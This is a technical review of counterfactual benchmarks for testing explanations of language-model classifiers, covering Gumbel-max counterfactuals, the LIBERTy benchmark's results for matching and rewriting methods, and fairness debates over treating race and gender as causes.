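The word "ambitious" in the original CV becomes "patient" in the counterfactual. If the noise for "patient" had been 0.2, its second score would have been −0.49 and the counterfactual would have kept "ambitious".

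"Funny" could not have replaced "ambitious", whatever the noise, because its probability fell by half and that of "ambitious" by only a quarter. This property, called counterfactual stability, means that the outcome can change only to an alternative that has become more probable relative to the original outcome. Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced both the property and the causal model in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* to study how individual hospital patients would have fared under a different treatment policy.

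Chatzi and colleagues need the original noise, which is available only if they generated the text themselves. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) infer noise that could have produced a text when nobody recorded the original, in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. At each position, they draw a score for the word that appears, then draw scores for all the other words conditional on their being lower. They subtract each word's log probability from its score to get its noise. Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, so this method gives a range of counterfactuals.

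Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to study changes to a language model instead of changes to its instructions. In one experiment they altered GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6% of the counterfactuals mentioned Rome. Some changed more than the city. For example, a sentence about Bernard le Gendre founding the Louvre in 1308 became one about Pope Hadrian founding it in 1108.

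They treat the new founder as a side effect of the change, or as a sign that the model associates Rome with popes. The new founder could also be a reasonable indirect effect, like the applicant's master's degree, since a museum in Rome would presumably have had a different founder.

Fixing the noise doesn't guarantee that two texts stay similar. Each noise term is tied to a position in the text, so if the counterfactual needs one extra word early on, every later word gets the noise originally used for the next word. The Gumbel-max rule also favours the original wording. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that its counterfactuals always raise the probability of the observed token. In the example, a new draw for the experienced applicant would give "ambitious" 30% of the time, but the Gumbel-max rule keeps the word in 68% of cases when the original CV said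 "ambitious".

### More than one correct counterfactual

Other rules also draw each word with the right probability. A simple one lays the words end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the word at a random point. If "ambitious" comes first, it covers 0 to 0.4 in the original case and 0 to 0.3 after the change. A draw of 0.35 therefore gives "ambitious" originally and the next word on the line after the change. The counterfactual CV then contains "patient" or "funny", depending on which of them comes second.

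The table shows how often each rule leads to each counterfactual word, given that the original word was "ambitious".

| Rule | ambitious | patient | funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| Line: ambitious, patient, funny | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Line: ambitious, funny, patient | 75% | 0% | 25% |

All three rules produce the same probabilities for the short-experience CV, and likewise for the long-experience CV, so no amount of generated text could show which rule is right. Oberst and Sontag make this point with a four-outcome example and propose stability as a reason to prefer some rules to others. Stability excludes the third rule here, because that rule switches to "funny" even though that word lost the most probability. With other probabilities, the second rule would violate stability too.

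Researchers later found other rules besides Gumbel-max that satisfy stability. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore add an assumption from research on human choice, in which each option's score gets independent noise from the same distribution and the option with the highest total is chosen. They show that, under this assumption, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities, provided there are more than two words. But they chose the assumption for its simplicity and long history, and acknowledge that other choices are possible.

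The choice of rule can change the ICaCE, because the ICaCE depends on which counterfactual text belongs to which original. It does not change the CaCE, which compares two averages that depend only on the probabilities.

Benchmark builders who run a language model on their own computers can choose the rule it uses to draw words, and that rule becomes part of their data-generating process. They can't do this with GPT-4o, because its operator controls how it draws words. For texts that already exist, such as a real applicant's CV, there is no such rule to look up.

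### When the language model also supplies the causal relations

Toker and colleagues wrote their equations by hand, so the sizes of the effects among their concepts are somewhat arbitrary. Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, use a language model for the equations as well. In their sequence-driven SCM, the user only draws the causal graph and writes a sentence with a few permitted endings for each variable.

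In the introductory example, the weather influences whether a person goes to the gym or runs outside, and also whether their marathon time improves. To choose between the gym and running outside, the program prompts GPT-2 with only the sentences for that choice's direct causes, here the person's name and the weather. GPT-2 assigns a probability to each of the two permitted endings, and the program rescales these to add up to 1 and uses them to draw one ending. Because the prompt leaves out the other variables, they can't influence the choice.

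The graph does not have to be realistic. In a second version, exercise and marathon times influence the weather. Bynum and Cho generated 1,000 cases from each graph and measured the correlation between exercise and marathon time with and without holding the weather constant. Doing so weakened the correlation when the weather was a common cause and strengthened it when the weather was a common effect, as causal theory predicts.

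The main application is a benchmark with 14 variables about breast cancer patients. It tests statistical methods for estimating how the level of a protein called PD-L1 affects the choice of therapy, not explanations of models. Each variable has ten versions of its sentence, to vary the wording. With GPT-2, a higher level of PD-L1 had no effect on average on the probability of one particular drug combination. With Llama 3, it always increased that probability. The causal graph was the same in both cases, so the user's choice of language model determined the causal relation.

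Toker and colleagues' equations for LIBERTy show how gender leads to a degree and a degree to a better label. The main disadvantage of a sequence-driven SCM, by comparison, is that one has to run the language model to find out whether an arrow stands for a strong effect or none. Bynum and Cho list this as a limitation, along with the influence of the exact phrasing.

Their counterfactuals also follow a looser definition, in which the program keeps the background variables and everything else the changed concept cannot affect, but redraws everything downstream at random. If the CV dataset worked this way, changing the applicant's gender would also redraw all her degrees, and she might gain a master's degree by chance alone. The breast cancer benchmark avoids this problem because the therapy is the only variable downstream of PD-L1, and Bynum and Cho use its probability instead of a drawn value.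 In a graph with mediators, one could record Gumbel noise for each choice and reuse it in the counterfactual.

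## What the generated texts revealed about explanation methods

Having a language model rewrite the text was among the best explanation methods when tested on reviews that people had edited, but it ranked sixth out of seven on LIBERTy's texts. Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart worked on both studies.

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained three of them (DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5) on the generated texts. These models picked the right one of three labels for 49% to 74% of the texts. The other two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, received only written instructions. GPT-4o classified texts it had written.

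### Scoring the order of two effects

The first measure is the error from CEBaB, averaged over its three distances (L2, cosine and norm difference). The second turns order-faithfulness, which Gat and colleagues defined as a yes-or-no property of a method, into a score for a single text. With t₁ and t₂ for the measured effects of two changes, and e₁ and e₂ for the estimates,

order-faithfulness = share of classes in which t₁ − t₂ and e₁ − e₂ have the same sign.

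Suppose a hiring model sorts CVs into three classes, and an explanation method estimates how a master's degree and volunteering would each change one applicant's probabilities:

| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of the degree | −0.40 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Measured effect of volunteering | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Difference | −0.30 | −0.05 | +0.35 |
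| Estimated effect of the degree | −0.20 | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| Estimated effect of volunteering | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Difference | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.06 |

The signs agree for the first and third classes, so the score is 0.67. The estimates are mostly much too small, but this does not affect the score. The benchmark averages the score over many texts and pairs of changes.

Guessing the signs at random would score 0.5 on average. A method can score lower if it tends to get the signs wrong, or if it often gives two changes identical estimates, because a difference of zero has no sign to match.

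A method that always reports no effect provides a useful baseline for the error. Its L2 distance and norm difference both equal the length of the measured effect, and its cosine distance is undefined but can be set to 1. With the average effect sizes that Toker and colleagues report, its error would be about 0.55.

### Three ways to estimate an effect

LIBERTy tests five matching methods, which all average the explained model's outputs for the three closest texts that have the new concept value. They differ in how they define "closest".

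ConVecs, a method proposed by Toker and colleagues, compares texts by their predicted concepts. A separate DeBERTa model estimates the probability of every value of every concept, and ConVecs joins these probabilities into one list. A CV's list has 23 numbers, including two for gender and four for education. The closest texts are those whose lists have the highest cosine similarity to the original's. Unlike Approx, which needs an exact match or, failing that, a match with one exception, ConVecs can take into account uncertain predictions, such as similar probabilities for a bachelor's and a master's degree.

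Fine-tuned matching measures similarity without using the concepts. It trains a DeBERTa model to predict the label, such as the applicant's quality, and compares the representations that this model computes. The two remaining matching methods compare representations from language models not trained on the task.

LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, removes a concept from the explained model's representation, as INLP does, but calculates the result in one step. It removes everything that a linear classifier could use to detect the concept while changing the representation as little as possible.

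Toker and colleagues ran LEACE only on the forum posts, where removing a symptom such as dizziness has a clear meaning because "absent" is one of its three values. Gender in the CVs has no such value, since every applicant is either a man or a woman. LEACE also needs access to the model's internals, so they could use it only on the three trained models. Even on the forum posts, it can't represent a change that adds a symptom or makes it stronger.

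### Results for single texts

The table gives averages over the five explained models, except for LEACE.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness | Interviews | Forum posts | CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Matching with a sentence embedding | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
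| Matching with untrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | – | 0.46 | – |

The last three columns show order-faithfulness for each dataset. Even the best method scores only about halfway between guessing and perfect. Rewriting ranks effects no better than guessing, and its error is about the same as if it always reported no effect.

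LEACE ranked last partly because its tests were harder. On the same posts and the same three models, rewriting had an error of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.47, which is close to LEACE's results. Fine-tuned matching had an error of 0.29 and an order-faithfulness of 0.79.

The averages also hide large differences between the explained models:

| Explained model | Fine-tuned matching: error | Order-faithfulness | Rewriting: error | Order-faithfulness |
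|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Fine-tuned matching works much better for the small trained models than for the two models people would be more likely to use as general-purpose classifiers. For GPT-4o's judgements of CVs, rewriting had the lowest error of any method (0.43, against 0.50 for fine-tuned matching), although its order-faithfulness was slightly lower (0.60 against 0.65).

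### Why fine-tuned matching works so well

Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the label teaches the encoder which texts are alike for the task. But this training should also cause a problem, because an encoder that has learned to predict quality places CVs of similar quality close together. A weak applicant's closest match is then another weak applicant, so the explained model gives both CVs similar outputs and the estimated effect is close to zero. Gat and colleagues had tried a label-trained encoder on the restaurant reviews, where its error of 0.66 was no better than the error from using a random review as the match.

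In LIBERTy, the method does best when the explained model is DeBERTa. On the interviews, its error for DeBERTa was only 0.11 and its order-faithfulness 0.93. This is surprising because the matching encoder is also a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label, which should make the problem worst in this case. The scores are also surprising because a measured effect includes chance differences between the two generated interviews, which a method that has never processed the second interview cannot predict.

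One would expect scores like these if the search had somehow used the counterfactual. When Gat and colleagues deliberately added the human-written counterfactuals to the texts their learned method could choose from, its error fell from 0.52 to 0.09. LIBERTy's design should prevent this, since the texts reserved for training the explanation methods include no counterfactuals. The scores may have a harmless cause, such as DeBERTa's outputs depending on the concepts in a very regular way. Before anyone relies on the method, it would be worth rerunning the published code to check whether the search used the counterfactual.

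The reversal between matching and rewriting doesn't depend on the answer, because ConVecs and Approx also did clearly better than rewriting on average.

### Why rewriting fell behind

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reference texts. They think imitating human editors improves a method's score on CEBaB but no longer helps when the reference texts come from the equations.

This is a plausible criticism of CEBaB, but the comparison in LIBERTy is uneven too. Matching uses texts that GPT-4o wrote from the same equations, so they contain GPT-4o's phrasing habits and the combinations of concepts that the equations tend to produce. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which does the rewriting, edits each text without any examples from this process, so it has no information about how often the equations change a bachelor's degree to a master's when the person's gender is changed from female to male.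 Matching also averages over three texts, which helped it considerably on the restaurant reviews.

Toker and colleagues recognise that the rewriter lacks this information, and conclude that small methods built on causal principles are more promising than large language models. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that methods with data from the process beat one without it. This advantage can exist in practice, since a company that wants to explain its hiring model usually has many past applications to draw on, though it would also need to know their concept values. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tests language models' explanations of their own answers, also takes its counterfactuals from existing data. It warns that unconstrained edits by language models often drift from natural examples.

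Not knowing the equations can't be the whole explanation, however. It should matter least on the forum posts, where only two of the seven symptoms influence another symptom. For the other five, a good editor would change only the symptom. Yet rewriting did worst on these posts. Further evidence is that Approx and ConVecs came closer to the measured total effects than rewriting did, even though they aim at the direct effect. They look for texts in which all the other concepts, including the mediators, stay the same.

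Unfamiliar wording might explain some of the gap. The trained models were trained on GPT-4o's descriptions of a slight fever, and may respond differently to Gemini's. But Llama and GPT-4o had no such training, and rewriting did even worse for them, with an order-faithfulness on the forum posts of 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.10 for Llama.

A score of 0.10 is much too low to come from random errors. If the rewrites had left Llama's output unchanged, the estimates would have had no sign, which could explain the score, but the error would then have been at most about 0.55. It was 0.78, so many of the estimates must have pointed in the wrong direction. Gemini's edits may have had the opposite of their intended effect, or something may have gone wrong in this part of the experiment. Leaving Llama out raises rewriting's average order-faithfulness only to 0.54, compared with 0.78 for fine-tuned matching,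 so the overall ranking would stay the same.

A further experiment could separate the possible causes by having GPT-4o itself edit the original texts, with instructions that list the new value of every concept the equations change. If the error remained high, the problem would be editing an existing text. If it fell sharply, the main problem would have been the rewriter's lack of information.

### The choice of prompt

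Toker and colleagues compared four rewriting prompts on the CVs, using the three trained models. The prompts differ in the information they give Gemini about the other concepts.

| Prompt | Instructions about other concepts | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Change | Leave everything else unchanged | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix All | Lists all concepts | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fix Confounders | Names the confounders and forbids changing them | 0.55 | 0.55 |
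| Mediators and Confounders | Also names the mediators and allows them to change | 0.57 | 0.54 |

They describe the last prompt as the best and use it in all their other experiments, but it ranks third on both measures in their own figures. According to causal theory, this is the prompt to use for a total effect, so the mistaken description makes the results look more favourable to the theory than they are.

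The figures also don't show that holding the other concepts fixed works better. Despite its name, the printed version of the Fix All prompt allows other concepts to change. It lists all the concepts and tells Gemini that some depend on the changed one and may need adjusting. Leaving Gemini to select those adjustments worked slightly better than telling it which concepts were mediators.

The choice of prompt probably made little difference to the comparison with matching. Even with Fix All, the error for the CVs would have been 0.54, while ConVecs had an error of 0.42 for the same three models.

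### Ranking concepts across a dataset

Toker and colleagues also tested whether the methods rank concepts correctly for a whole dataset. They gave each concept one number by summing the absolute values of its CaCE over the three classes and averaging over all changes to that concept. The score is the share of concept pairs that a method orders correctly, so guessing would again score 0.5. Seven concepts make 21 pairs, so a method with one misordered pair scores 0.95.

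Most methods do better on this task than on single texts, probably because averaging removes some of the noise. Fine-tuned matching scored 0.85, ConVecs 0.82 and Approx 0.77. Rewriting averaged 0.61, but it scored 0.77 on the interviews, about the same as Approx, and 0.48 on the forum posts. For GPT-4o's judgements of the interviews, rewriting and fine-tuned matching each made one mistake in 21 pairs.

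The eighth method, ConceptSHAP with concept vectors from TCAV, was used only in this test and scored 0.41. TCAV and ConceptSHAP are meant for ranking concepts across a dataset, not for explaining single reviews as in CEBaB. However, ConceptSHAP divides the explained model's accuracy among concepts, and a concept can have a large effect on the output without adding to that accuracy, so some disagreement with the CaCE is to be expected.

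A method with a good average score can still make an important error. For GPT-4o's judgements of CVs, the three concepts with the largest measured effects were work experience, education and race. Fine-tuned matching, the best method in the benchmark, listed education, work experience and age, so someone using it to find the main influences on GPT-4o would have missed race.

### GPT-4o's sensitivity to race

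The pairs of texts can also be used, without any explanation method, to measure how much each explained model's predictions change when a concept changes. Toker and colleagues call the average total change in the class probabilities the model's sensitivity to the concept. They use the equations to compute the same quantity for the true label.

| Model | Interviews: race | Gender | Age | Department | CVs: race | Gender | Age | Education |
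|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.350 | 1.192 | 0.758 | 0.595 | 0.715 | 0.432 | 0.613 | 1.297 |
| T5 | 0.421 | 0.743 | 0.512 | 0.569 | 0.742 | 0.398 | 0.513 | 1.143 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 | 1.308 | 0.522 | 0.361 | 0.503 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.397 | 0.437 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 | 1.203 | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.355 | 0.679 |
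| True label | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 | 1.232 | 0.636 | 0.369 | 0.913 | 1.357 |

Toker and colleagues report that Llama and GPT-4o are less sensitive to demographic concepts, and believe that the models' developers trained them to be. In the abstract of the July 2026 version, they extend this to "proprietary LLMs" in general, although GPT-4o is the only proprietary model among the five.

The figures for race in the interviews contradict the claim. GPT-4o's sensitivity of 0.724 is the highest of the five models and about 1.5 times the effect on the true label. In the CVs, GPT-4o is less sensitive to race, gender and age than the trained models are. But it is also much less sensitive to education, and its sensitivity to certificates is only 38% of the effect on the true label. GPT-4o never learned from the labels, so there is no reason for its outputs to match them. Its general unfamiliarity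 with the invented equations would explain this pattern just as well as special training about demographics would.

The high figure for race doesn't prove racial bias, either, because these are total effects and race also influences the nurse's department in the equations. Changing a Black woman into an Asian woman, with average noise, moves her from intensive care to psychiatry. GPT-4o's output depends very strongly on the department, so it may be treating psychiatric wards as more dangerous regardless of race. Generating interviews in which only race changes would show whether the output depends on race itself. The equations make this easy, but Toker and colleagues report only total effects.

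Llama's figures for the interviews lie between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts, although the true effects range from 0.484 to 1.271. Llama may be reacting mainly to the new wording of each generated interview, regardless of which concept has changed. Regenerating the interviews from the same concept values would show how much of the 0.22 is noise.

Toker and colleagues also conclude that, of the trained models, Qwen best reflects the causal structure of the data. This is true for the interviews, but on the CVs DeBERTa's sensitivities are closer to the true effects on average, and Qwen assigns the right label only 49% of the time. Even sensitivities close to the true effects would be weak evidence that a model had learned the right structure, because the measure doesn't capture whether the output changed in the right direction.

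### Chains of counterfactuals

In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon, Reichart and colleagues later used LIBERTy's forum posts to try to draw a causal graph of how a language model gets from a text to a label. This graph is supposed to describe how the model's reading of one symptom affects its reading of another and how these readings lead to a diagnosis, whereas LIBERTy's equations describe how symptoms arise in patients.

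The method has four steps:

1. The explained model labels all the texts, and the rest of the procedure uses these labels instead of the correct ones.
2. The model proposes concepts that distinguish the classes. For each text and concept, it states which diagnoses the concept supports. A headache might support migraine and sinusitis but not influenza. With three diagnoses there are eight possible answers, from none to all.
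3. The model rewrites each text repeatedly to change one of these answers at a time, for example by removing the remark that light makes the headache worse. Each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next, which produces a chain.
4. A causal discovery algorithm infers the arrows of the graph from the statistical relationships in the enlarged set of texts. It allows loops, in which two concepts influence each other.

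The procedure accepts a rewrite only if the intended answer changes and no more than one or two others do. If a rewrite fails, the model gets up to five more attempts with feedback on what went wrong. The chains are meant to supply combinations of concepts that are rare in the original texts but that the algorithm needs to tell the arrows apart.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied this to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. On the forum posts, all three models proposed concepts that corresponded to the symptoms in LIBERTy's equations, but the arrows in the causal graphs differed between models.

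There is no correct graph to compare these graphs with, so the researchers tested whether the concepts with an arrow to the diagnosis predict it better than other sets of concepts do. For Gemini, the concepts with an arrow had an accuracy of 67%, against an average of 61% for the other sets. The figures were 67% against 59% for gpt-oss-20b and 63% against 56% for Qwen3. Guessing would give 33%.

This is modest support for the graphs. Every other set lacks at least one of the concepts with an arrow, and some contain only one or two concepts, so they naturally predict less. A concept can also predict the diagnosis well without influencing it, as colour predicted the orientation of the bars. And because the explained model proposes the concepts, rates them, rewrites the texts and checks its own rewrites, an error in how it describes its reasoning could go undetected at every step. Nussbaum-Hoffer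 and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend checks by people or other models.

LIBERTy could provide part of the missing test. If a graph has an arrow from dizziness to the diagnosis, removing dizziness from a post should change the model's output. The benchmark already contains pairs of posts that differ in this way. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues used the posts as raw material but did not compare their graphs with effects measured on these pairs.

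## What the test beds share, and what they cannot show

All the test beds work in much the same way. The experimenter lists some concepts, changes one of them in an input, runs the model being explained on both versions, and treats the difference in output as the reference effect. The test beds differ in how they produce the second version.

| Test bed | What makes the counterfactual | May mediators change? | How exact is the reference? | How natural are the inputs? |
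|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured bars, pasted objects | A drawing or pasting program | No | Exact | Simple drawings, visible composites |
| FunnyBirds | A rendering program | No | Exact for one part at a time | Artificial scenes |
| Photographs of celebrities | A learned image generator | Only if a causal model is added | Unknown, as the generator may alter other features | Real originals, generated counterfactuals |
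| Templated sentences | A program that swaps or deletes words | No | Exact, apart from the choice of name | Very short and repetitive |
| CEBaB | Crowdworkers | No | Noisy, usually one edit per change | Real reviews, edited by people |
| Rewritten tweets and exam questions | GPT-4 or GPT-4o | No | Depends on the rewriter's habits | Real originals, rewritten by a model |
| LIBERTy | Equations, then GPT-4o | Yes | Exact for the process, with chance differences in wording | Fluent but synthetic |

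None of the test beds combines natural inputs with an exact reference effect. An exact effect requires control over the whole process that produces the inputs, which researchers don't have for natural inputs such as restaurant reviews.

When two test beds disagree about a method, it is hard to tell why, because they usually differ in several ways. Rewriting by a language model did well on CEBaB and badly on LIBERTy, but LIBERTy also has a different writer, longer texts and mediators that change. To isolate the effect of the mediators, researchers could use LIBERTy's equations to generate a second set of CVs in which only the named concept changes, then score the same methods again. If rewriting then beat matching, the mediators would explain the reversal.

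### A causal model that is false of the world

LIBERTy's equations don't describe how real people get their degrees, which might cast doubt on any result that depends on them. Toker and colleagues reply that faithfulness concerns only the model being explained, which doesn't even need to have been trained on the generated data.

This is a good defence of the reference effects, but it doesn't show that the same explanation method would perform best under other equations. Approx, for example, is meant to estimate the direct effect, while LIBERTy measures the total effect. In the equation for education, gender has a coefficient of 0.4, which could be changed without changing the hiring model. If it were 0, gender would have no mediators, so its direct and total effects would be equal. If it were 1, changing an applicant from female to male would raise almost every degree by one level, and Approx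 would leave out the effect of that higher degree on hiring.

LIBERTy's three datasets give a first indication of how stable the ranking is. The table shows each method's error, averaged over the five explained models.

| Method | Interviews | Forum posts | CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| ConVecs | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Approx | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Matching with a sentence embedding | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
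| Matching with DeBERTa before fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Fine-tuned matching always ranks first, but the order of the other methods changes. Matching with a sentence embedding does worse than rewriting on the interviews and much better on the forum posts. The datasets also differ in subject and style, so their causal graphs may not explain the change. The three graphs are also a narrow test, because almost all their equations have the same form, a weighted sum plus bell-curve noise, rounded to a whole number.

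Research on causal estimation suggests that the form of the equations can matter a great deal. In *CausalProfiler*, Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) present a program that draws causal models at random from a range the user specifies, then generates data and causal questions with correct answers for each model. They used it to compare four neural methods for estimating average effects, with 500 causal models and 2,500 questions in each setting. The table gives the mean squared errors.

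| Causal models | DCM | NCM | VACA | CausalNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations, 15–20 variables, 1,000 samples | 0.153 | 0.462 | 0.421 | 0.463 |
| Small neural networks, 15–20 variables, 1,000 samples | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Small neural networks, 20–25 variables, 50 samples | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.036 |

DCM goes from best to worst when neural networks replace the linear equations, even though the number of variables and the amount of data stay the same. Its result on the linear models needs a caveat even though it ranks best there, because its largest error was 34. VACA's result on the linear models is also hard to interpret, because it failed to produce a usable answer 53% of the time.

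Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) collect further evidence in *Position*. They describe an experiment in which Curth and colleagues took a standard benchmark with real data and invented outcomes and changed only the equation for the outcome. The ranking of the methods changed considerably. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues also tested a method for answering counterfactual questions on two causal models that produce identical data but different counterfactuals. The method always converged on the same model, so it would look excellent on a benchmark built on that model and useless on one built on the other.

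Fitting the equations to real data doesn't solve the problem either. Poinsot and colleagues tested RealCause, a program trained on a real dataset to generate similar data with known effects. On one version of the data, where the true effect was 4.02, the effect in the generated data was off by an average of 0.38 over 20 random seeds, and by as much as 1.77. The best estimation method under one seed could be among the worst under another.

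Neither paper tests explanation methods, and CausalProfiler generates only tables of numbers, so this evidence is indirect. But researchers borrowed S-Learner and matching from causal estimation, and the methods probably still have this sensitivity when used to explain models.

The question could be settled for the CVs with fairly little work. A researcher could keep the causal graph, draw new coefficients twenty times and count how often each explanation method comes first. Each draw would need about 1,800 new CVs for testing and for the explanation methods. Llama and GPT-4o, which received only instructions, would need no retraining.

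The result would still depend on how one draws the coefficients. CausalProfiler can in principle produce any discrete causal model within the chosen range, but it will rarely produce a linear one unless the user asks for it. Poinsot and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the distribution of their causal models, along with the models themselves, the causal questions, the training data and the generating procedure. They still consider synthetic experiments indispensable, because no real dataset contains the answer to a counterfactual question.

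### Concepts that cannot change on their own

Some concepts logically cannot change on their own. An applicant who moves into the 33–44 age group, for example, must leave the 24–32 group. The usual solution is to treat mutually exclusive properties as values of a single variable, as LIBERTy does with age. The effect of being 33 to 44 is then defined only as the effect of moving there from another age group.

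That doesn't prevent impossible combinations of different variables. In LIBERTy's interviews, the youngest nurses are 24 to 32 years old, and the longest careers last 20 to 25 years. An intervention can therefore call for a 32-year-old who has been a nurse for at least 20 years and so started by the age of 12. Such cases are probably rare in the published texts, since human raters scored the texts 4.92 out of 5 for logical consistency. But a model's response to such a nurse is little evidence of how it treats real ones, and benchmark designers should exclude these combinations before generating any text.

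The objection is more serious for social categories. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, attack the assumption of modularity, which says that one can change any mechanism in a causal model without altering the rest. Their example is a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass and to believe in the resurrection. Modularity would allow all Catholics to switch to Saturday services at a temple while "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects. This makes no sense, because these practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is (in the paper's terms, they constitute the category) and not effects of it.

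Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex works the same way. The University of California at Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants to its graduate schools, but the gap disappeared within individual departments. The standard causal diagram has one arrow from sex to the choice of department and another from sex to admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society. They therefore reject the idea that sex is a trait separate from such associations, with a direct effect that one could isolate.

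If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, it is unclear what LIBERTy's arrow from gender to education represents. But a benchmark changes a text, and the explained model's output for that text is a definite number whatever gender is. They accept that individual cases are easy to alter. For example, one can tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and record the decision. Their argument applies to how we describe the difference between two such decisions, especially to calling it the effect of the category.

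Others have responded by being more specific about what changes. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) traces one such response to Greiner and Rubin, who study the perception of race instead of race itself, for example by varying the name on a CV. (The same paper also describes Pearl's more permissive view, which allows hypothetical interventions, such as changing the moon's gravity to explain the tides.) *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that changing the origin declared on a CV leaves out everything else that would differ if the applicant really came from elsewhere. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) instead argues that if a protected attribute is a social construct that influences a person's other features, those features should change with it.

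Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that both choices give well-defined causal effects. Suppose a prosecutor reads a file and decides whether to charge someone. Comparing files for a Black and a white person arrested in the same poor neighbourhood of Brooklyn gives an all-else-equal effect. Comparing the file of a Black person arrested there with that of a white person arrested on the Upper East Side gives a within-race effect, which includes the real difference in where the two groups are arrested. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour a Hispanic candidate, and found a preference with the within-race effect but none with the all-else-equal effect.

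In LIBERTy's equations, nothing influences race, gender or age. The average total effect of race is therefore the difference between the average outputs for CVs from each group, which is a within-race effect in Leavitt's sense. A reader who denies that race causes education can still accept this effect as a comparison between typical CVs of two groups. The individual effects are harder to defend this way, because they depend on which degree a particular woman would have had as a man, and only the invented equation determines that.

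*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes using backtracking counterfactuals for social categories, which avoids assuming modularity. A backtracking counterfactual leaves all the equations intact and instead alters the background conditions to produce the change. In the invented town, no suburban flat is as small as 60 square metres, so a backtracking counterfactual that makes a suburban flat this small would also have to make it central. None of the test beds in the table uses backtracking counterfactuals.

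LIBERTy has another problem, unrelated to the philosophy of race, because it treats its codes for race as quantities. The codes are 0 for Black, 1 for Hispanic, 2 for white and 3 for Asian, and the equation for education multiplies them by 0.4. Changing an applicant from Black to Asian therefore adds 1.2 to the sum, three times as much as changing from Black to Hispanic. Each single step adds as much as changing from female to male. In the interviews, each step directly lowers the sum for workplace violence by 0.2, but it also raises the sum for the department by 0.4, which adds 0.2 back to the violence sum before rounding.

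Numbering the four groups differently would change the total effects of race even though the explained model stayed the same. Toker and colleagues can again reply that the equations need not be true, but the effects would still depend on the numbering. The benchmark also averages all changes of race into one importance score, so race's rank among the concepts partly reflects the numbering. A table with separate probabilities for each group would avoid the artificial order that numbering creates.

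The choice between the two kinds of effect also arises for ordinary features of language. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which nearly always occurs with positive emotion. It estimates what it calls the natural effect of optimism, which includes part of the emotion's effect. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) tries to separate the two effects, and states that the estimate is valid only with a good approximation of all the rest of the text.

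### Cues that nobody listed

A test bed can score an explanation only on the concepts it lists, but the model being explained may depend on something else. Suppose a hiring model bases its decisions almost entirely on applicants' occupations. In LIBERTy, occupation is part of the persona, which is the same in both CVs of a pair, so all the measured effects would be close to zero. An explanation method that returned zero for every listed concept would then have a low error without identifying occupation as what drives the model.

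LIBERTy records the persona, so the remedy here is simple. One could swap the persona, hold all the concept values fixed, and measure how much the output changes. A large change would show that the list of concepts is missing something important.

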